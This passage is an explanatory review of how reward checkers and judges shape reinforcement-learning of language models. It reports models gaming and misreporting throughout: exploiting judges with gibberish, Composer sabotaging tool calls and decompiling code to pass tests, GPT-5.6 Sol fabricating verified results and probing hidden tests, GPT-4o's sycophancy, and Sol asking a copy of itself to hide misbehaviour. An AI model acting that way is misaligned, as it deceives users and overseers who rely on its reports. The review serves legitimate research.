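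In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well several checkers grade mathematics, then trained a model with some of them. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four datasets and compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, after confirming on a sample that people nearly always agreed with GPT-4o.

Over 99% of the answers that three popular rule-based programs accepted were correct (their precision). Recall, the share of correct answers that a program accepts, averaged 86% for the simplest program, which mostly compares strings, and 92% to 93% for the two that can interpret mathematical notation. Typical correct answers that the programs rejected were "45°" where the reference answer was π/4, and a written-out formula where the reference used the symbol for combinations.

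Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only strong models can solve and whose answers rules tend to misjudge. A rule that suits a model at the start of training may therefore reject more of the model's correct answers later.

A model judge can recover some of these answers. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid filter, the rule grades every answer, and the judge then checks only the ones the rule rejected. This preserves most of the rule's precision, because the judge can't overturn an acceptance. With an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge, recall on one dataset rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

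They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on that dataset. The table shows each judge's precision and recall on answers the rule had rejected, averaged over the four datasets. It also shows the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests.

| Filter | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rule and untuned judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
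| Rule and judge tuned by Huang and colleagues | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |
| Rule and general-verifier, an existing tuned judge | 90% | 86% | 57.0 |

The model scored 41.0 before training, so the rule alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the untuned judge raised the score by 2.3 points and training time by about a quarter. On general science questions, where the rule accepted only 47% of correct answers, a hybrid with general-verifier scored 45.0 and the rule alone scored 41.4. Each score is from the best checkpoint of a run, so small differences, such as 57.3 versus 57.0, mean little.

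Huang and colleagues had tuned the judge by sampling its own verdicts and training it on those that agreed with GPT-4o, which is itself self-training with a filter. After about 450 steps of training against this judge, the model's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o rated the same answers lower. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the tuned judge accepted. The model's accuracy then collapsed, and the score of 55.6 comes from before the collapse. On the science questions, the model trained with this judge scored 35.9, slightly below its untrained score of 36.4.

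### Why accuracy on fixed answers predicted so little

Testing a judge on fixed answers measures how well it scores text that models already write, but training against it pushes a model toward whatever text the judge overrates, including text the model almost never wrote before.

Suppose a model never solves a particular question, and one in 10,000 of its answers is a single bracket. The judge accepts the bracket 30% of the time and other wrong answers 1% of the time. An audit of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no brackets, so this flaw barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. But each round of training on accepted answers makes brackets 30 times more common relative to other wrong answers, so after three rounds they make up 73% of the answers. The model may then start giving brackets to questions it could have solved.

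Huang and colleagues tested the judges with 13 kinds of trick answer. The tuned judge accepted nearly meaningless symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time, and the untuned one 23.6%. The untuned judge accepted gibberish about twice as often as the tuned one (20.8% against 10.6%), yet the model in training never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to find the trick. Another tuned judge, general-verifier, accepted 18.1% of gibberish answers and wasn't exploited either, so fine-tuning a judge doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

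Chance probably affects the outcome too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with one judge in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. In the same study, training the judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, but a new search still found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

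Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, which Huang and colleagues call discriminative, were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the trick answers in any of six main categories. A phrase such as "I know the answer is correct" can steer a judge's written reasoning, which discriminative judges don't produce. In training, the rewards from a hybrid with xVerify-3B stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The model trained with this hybrid scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% for the rule alone. The result is promising, but it comes from only one discriminative judge.

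A filter's accuracy still matters, but a much more accurate filter doesn't always produce a much better model. In another comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than a standard rule-based checker, and using it to supply the reward raised the model's score by only 0.8 points more than using the checker.

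### Checklists and overall verdicts

Many instructions contain several requirements, such as a length limit, a required phrase and a forbidden word. A judge can give one verdict on the whole response or check the requirements one at a time. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on about 56,000 such instructions.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each instruction, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions. A judge model answered the questions for each response, which got partial credit for the requirements it met. The judges were two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. A program can check these requirements exactly, so Dash and colleagues could also train on the exact rule and measure every model against it. The scores below are from IFEval, a test of 541 instructions.

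| Reward in training | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.8% | 85.6% |
| Checklist | 84.2% | 85.0% |

The model scored 73.9% before training and 88.9% after training on the exact rules. This training had an advantage because its rules belong to the same family as those in the test.

Partial credit can help here because it still ranks the failures in a group when complete success is rare. It seemed to help in the search experiments too. But it also rewards incomplete responses.

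Checking items separately also makes the reward less noisy. When the smaller judge graded whole responses, it approved 47.7% of the correct ones and 33.8% of the faulty ones. On single requirements, the figures were 87.3% and 28.3%. Consider a response that misses one of six requirements. Fixing it raises the expected checklist score by

$$\frac{0.873 - 0.283}{6} \approx 0.10,$$

while judging errors give that score a standard deviation of about 0.14. With an overall verdict, fixing the response raises the expected score by about 0.14, but the standard deviation is about 0.49. The improvement is thus 70% as large as the noise with the checklist and 29% as large with the overall verdict. For the larger judge, the same calculation gives 65% and 55%, so the checklist has much less to add. The calculation treats errors on different items as independent and near misses as no harder to catch than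 other faults, which is probably too optimistic.

It also doesn't fully explain the result for the larger judge, whose overall verdicts worked slightly better in training. This judge approved only 55.2% of the responses that passed the exact rule. Dash and colleagues note that some of the rejections may be reasonable. A response that lists *1984* as science fiction can pass every formal check, but a judge might reject it because many people call the book political fiction. The judge's accuracy was measured against the exact rule, which ignored part of what the judge was assessing.

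The wording of the criteria mattered as much as the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1% with Command R7B's own checklists, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Using the true list with exact checks instead of the judge raised the score only to 87.2%.

### When the model grades itself

Dash and colleagues also used Command R7B as its own judge. When a fixed copy of the original model answered the checklist questions, training did not improve the score, which went from 73.9% to 73.8%. When the model in training was the judge, the score fell to 55.1% within 400 steps.

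The difference arises because a model trained against a fixed judge can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores highly. When the same parameters are used for both roles, the model can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Training reinforces either change, and the model with shared parameters ended up answering "yes" to almost every question.

They reduced this inflation by training the model on grading examples with known labels, asking it each question several times, and penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist. This raised the score to 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding recent outputs, labelled only when repeated votes mostly agreed, raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. These runs were shorter than those with an outside judge, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The method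 relied on labels from outside the model, as did the self-judging experiments that used an answer key.

### Rubrics for tasks without an exact rule

Rubrics extend the checklist idea to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a judge's rubric scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, rubrics based on reference answers (examples of good answers) led to a score of 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

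*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared written criteria with implicit filters. Its checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but it trained better models. This is another case in which accuracy on fixed outputs did not predict training results.

A strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In a study of medical rubrics that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had apparently made the model better at meeting the listed criteria but worse at something the rubric left out.

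### Random and wrong rewards

gwern's argument that filters matter less than new information gets some support from experiments in which a filter with no information worked almost as well as a correct one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but helped Llama and OLMo models little or not at all. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

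Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits, or clips, how far one update can change the model. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit strengthens habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random. In Qwen's case, one useful habit is reasoning in a style that resembles computer code.
- Another group blames contamination, the overlap between the Qwen model's training data and the test. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
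- A third group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything. They found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family as well, and attribute them to the strength of the starting model.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the disagreement remains open.

Wrong labels can reduce accuracy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower when they replaced 10% of the answers and 9.8 points lower when they replaced all of them.

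A similar control exists for open-ended instructions. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for writing text to which a second model assigned high probability, and varied only the second model. When the second model had random parameters, and so had not learned any language, the trained model's responses still beat the original's 55.8% of the time, counting ties as half. With real language models, the figure was between 59% and 70%, and stronger ones generally gave better results. Most of the gain therefore depended on a meaningful reward. Language models, rather than people, judged which responses were better. A network with random parameters may also score some texts consistently higher than others, so it is not the same as a random reward.

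### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why some inaccurate filters work nearly as well as correct ones. Each GRPO step sums the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do serious harm only if errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

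To measure this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates from correct rewards differ if they use different questions, so they split the questions into halves and corrected for this sampling noise:

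$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

$X$ is the cosine between the tested reward's update on one half and the correct reward's update on the other. $Y$ is the cosine between the correct reward's updates on the two halves, and $Z$ is the same cosine for the tested reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B before any training.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Corrected cosine with the correct update |
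|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Correct labels, flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | – | −0.42 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The length rule reversed the labels of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so its errors followed the same pattern on every question. It nearly destroyed the direction, while random flips at the same error rate left it intact.

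If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the correct one, the same factor $J$ that appeared in the error-rate formula. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the expected update points the same way but is 40% as large. Random errors also add noise, but over $B$ questions this noise grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, while the shared part of the correct signal grows as $B$. A consistent error also grows as $B$, so a larger batch can't remove it.

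Mistakes in the majority votes behaved like random errors. In the first batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 questions. The update still raised the expected correct reward on 82% of those 76, because the update depended mostly on the other questions.

The learned reward model had a small, consistent error. The cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and its uncertainty interval excluded 1. Wilson and colleagues measured this before training, with one off-the-shelf reward model, so the result doesn't capture the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found later in training.

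Similar directions at each step also don't guarantee the same result. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with rewards from majority voting and, separately, from correct labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority voting and 26.2 points with correct labels, but the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose by 2.6 points with majority voting and 9.9 points with correct labels. Longer runs can go much worse. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward from majority voting kept rising.

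Full training runs with random flips give mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a programming experiment, flipping 10% of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Random errors can therefore hurt performance even when they leave the direction of learning unchanged.

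### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Filters compared | Outcome | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Answer check, outcome and process reward models | Similar answer errors; fewer reasoning errors with a reward model when training began without human solutions | One dataset; raters often disagreed about reasoning errors |
| Huang and colleagues | Rule alone, rule with various model judges | An untuned judge added 2.3 points; the model exploited one tuned judge | Mostly one 7B model; small differences between single runs |
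| Dash and colleagues | Exact rule, checklist, overall verdict, self-grading | Checklists helped with the weaker judge; unprotected self-grading collapsed | One small model; requirements that a program can check |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Rubrics with and without reference answers | Reference answers raised the health score from 32.0 to 35.9 | Score depends on a judge as well as the rubric |
| *Spurious Rewards* | Correct and random rewards | Random rewards gave one Qwen model most of the gain; Llama and OLMo benefited little | Possible test contamination; cause disputed |
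| Gorbett and Shirazi | Scoring models with real and random parameters | Real models gave larger gains | Very small trained model; model judges chose the winners |
| Wilson and colleagues | Correct labels, random and patterned errors, majority vote, reward model | Random errors preserved the direction of the update; patterned errors changed it | Mostly measured before training; short runs on one model |

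## Developers' reports on deployed systems

Developers usually combine several filters in a product and seldom publish controlled comparisons that would separate the filters' effects. Their reports describe full-size models and real users, which most experiments lack. But the reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and the company chose to describe, so they can't show how common such failures are.

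### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's published guidelines and is liked by users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to one of these models, GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

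The new version of ChatGPT was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged a possible risk to mental health, since many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people were using it each week.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, more specific explanation, OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that ratings can also favour agreeable answers, as studies of raters had found. OpenAI believes that the combined changes to GPT‑4o weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

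Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. Any two of the changes would leave the frank answer ahead by 0.06, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training would compound that lead.

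OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its scores on mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

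The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores had the same weakness.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

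OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.
- It would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and let users choose among several personalities.

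OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its posts also do not establish how much those ratings contributed to the problem. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have to train the same model with and without them.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

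Other developers score outputs by what users do during normal use of a product. Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects many user judgments without paying raters.

Jain (2025) and two co-authors describe the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, its expected reward is

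$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Although the formula is written down, it doesn't specify what makes a programmer accept a suggestion, so the filter is still implicit.

This form of reinforcement learning needs data from the current model, so after each update Cursor gives the new version to users and collects their reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accept about as many suggestions as before, assuming they do the same amount of editing. The improvement therefore comes from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.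 Jain and co-authors don't report how often the accepted code was correct, and a programmer can accept a bug without noticing.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement in users' reactions.

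Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make a broken tool call deliberately on tasks that it would probably fail. An agent acts through tool calls, such as requests to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If success earned +1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a success probability of $p$ would have an expected reward of $2p - 1$. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so a discarded example, which contributes nothing, would be better. Cursor removed the incentive by counting broken calls as failures. Tab's reward creates a similar incentive on purpose, because users want Tab to show nothing when it is unsure.

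The other trick exploited the part of the reward that was based on edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward function.

Both faults were in Cursor's rules for turning users' reactions into scores, not in the users' judgement. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, because each attempt in effect produces a bug report. This is plausible for broken or missing code but less convincing for flattery, since GPT-4o's test users liked the sycophantic version.

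### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested behavioural scores on an app from Chai Research, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. A version of GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. The researchers did not train the chatbot on the scores, so the experiment shows what such a filter selects, but not what would happen after many rounds of training on its choices.

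The developers compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each one on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
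|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three filters, the one that produced the longest conversations brought the fewest people back. A developer who measured only conversation length would have chosen it, although Irvine and colleagues say companies often try to maximise retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third filters could be due to chance.

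Users' star ratings were less useful than their behaviour. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones. A reward model that predicted three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

Conversation length also depended on factors other than the text. An added delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. According to the abstract, reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest increase in the paper's tables is 51%, and the paper still has placeholders for some numbers.

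None of these measures shows whether the conversations helped users. Retention can also rise because a chatbot flatters people, as the advice experiments suggested.

### Goblins and other unwanted habits

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

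The source of the goblin mentions was a feature that let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did in other responses. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that researchers audited, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

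This is an example of the covariance identity in a deployed product. Nobody had asked for goblins, but they became more common because they were correlated with the reward. OpenAI does not say how it computed the personality reward. It could have used human choices or a model judge with written instructions, and either could have produced the effect.

OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality's instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a more serious kind of spread, in which learning to game tests led to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. OpenAI also reused model-written outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the two words.

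OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, its outputs mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them. Removing the faulty reward therefore did not immediately remove the habit earlier models had learned from it.

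The evidence for this explanation is better than in the GPT-4o case, because researchers compared the reward's scores for outputs with and without the words and tracked the habit in both settings. But OpenAI did not publish a training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward.

A simple bug in a reward can teach a model to deceive. Jayjader, a commenter on a web forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a training bug had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. This became the most common form of deception OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports no sign of it in simulated conversations with the newer model.

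### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

Concern about reward hacking led DeepSeek to use hand-coded rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a first model, R1-Zero, with two kinds of rules. One checks accuracy using known answers or test cases, and the other checks that the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required format.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because it had found they could lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero reasoned well but often mixed languages, so for the main model, R1, DeepSeek added a rule that rewarded using the language of the question. The rule made the reasoning easier to read, which the accuracy check had not measured, but slightly reduced performance.

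DeepSeek used reward models fitted to preferences to judge whether general answers were helpful or harmless, because rules could not. It used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, after finding that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues' results suggest the same remedy of stopping early.

### Models that game tests

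Hand-coded checks have their own problems when the model can act on a computer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks made by deleting a feature from working software. The model has to rebuild the feature, and the software's existing tests determine its reward.

As Composer improved, it found ways to complete tasks without doing the intended work. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an external library's interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools based on AI agents. More thorough tests would not necessarily have prevented them, because tests check what the finished code does, not how the model produced it. The developer also has to remove traces of the answer from the environment or monitor how the model works.

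Developers report similar behaviour outside training in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. The script had assigned the known answer, which the calculation described in the draft had never produced.

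To estimate how often such behaviour occurs, OpenAI had Sol continue past conversations and coding sessions, and used another model to look for misconduct. In ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own coding sessions, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though the absolute rate was low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is one cause, but it doesn't trace the behaviour to a particular reward, so the system card is evidence that the model cheats but doesn't show that a flawed check taught it to.

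OpenAI also searched Sol's written reasoning for what it calls metagaming, meaning thoughts about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 in a set of alignment tests, especially when the task was impossible, but hardly at all in the simulated conversations and coding sessions. The rate during training varied between datasets and rose slightly overall. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased during some of the reinforcement learning of o3 and later models. A model can think about its grader without cheating, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

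Impossible coding problems measure gaming more cleanly, because no honest solution can pass. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a gaming rate of 37.5% for that model, falling to 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat. Both rates were lower than for any earlier model in the comparison. Because these problems are designed to provoke cheating, the rates are weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary programming work.

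### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

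The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the last figure is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

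METR used these tasks to evaluate Sol, not to train it, so the result doesn't show that checks used in training reinforced cheating. But a developer who trained on similar tasks would have the same three options. Counting cheating as success would reinforce it. Leaving it out would let a model avoid a low score on a hard task by cheating, as Composer did by making broken tool calls. Counting it as failure would discourage detectable cheating but could favor methods that are harder to detect.

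### How developers noticed the failures

Some reports give enough detail to compare how a problem came to light.

| Failure | How the developer noticed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Early usage and feedback after release | Three days from the start of the release; five until the old version was back |
| Goblins and gremlins | User complaints and a researcher's observation, then an audit of rewards | First clearly seen in November 2025; explained publicly in April 2026 |
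| Composer's avoidance of edits | Monitoring of how often it edited code | Not reported |
| Composer 2.5's workarounds | Monitoring with AI agents | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Monitoring of internal use, and METR's tests | Before general release |

GPT-4o's behaviour changed sharply between two versions, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version without first identifying the cause. Mentions of goblins increased slowly, and a single mention seemed harmless. Users had complained only that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI counted goblins in the resulting investigation because a safety researcher had happened to see a few and asked to include them. Even then, the numbers didn't look alarming until they rose again with GPT-5.4.

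Users are less likely to notice when a model games a test, because the result may look like finished work. Developers mostly found these cases by watching the model's actions or reading its reasoning, which outsiders often can't do. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning and told it about internal incidents, but had to approve what METR published. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change any conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

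METR finds Sol's failures somewhat reassuring because they were fairly obvious and OpenAI detected and reported them. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer failures, since that model might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
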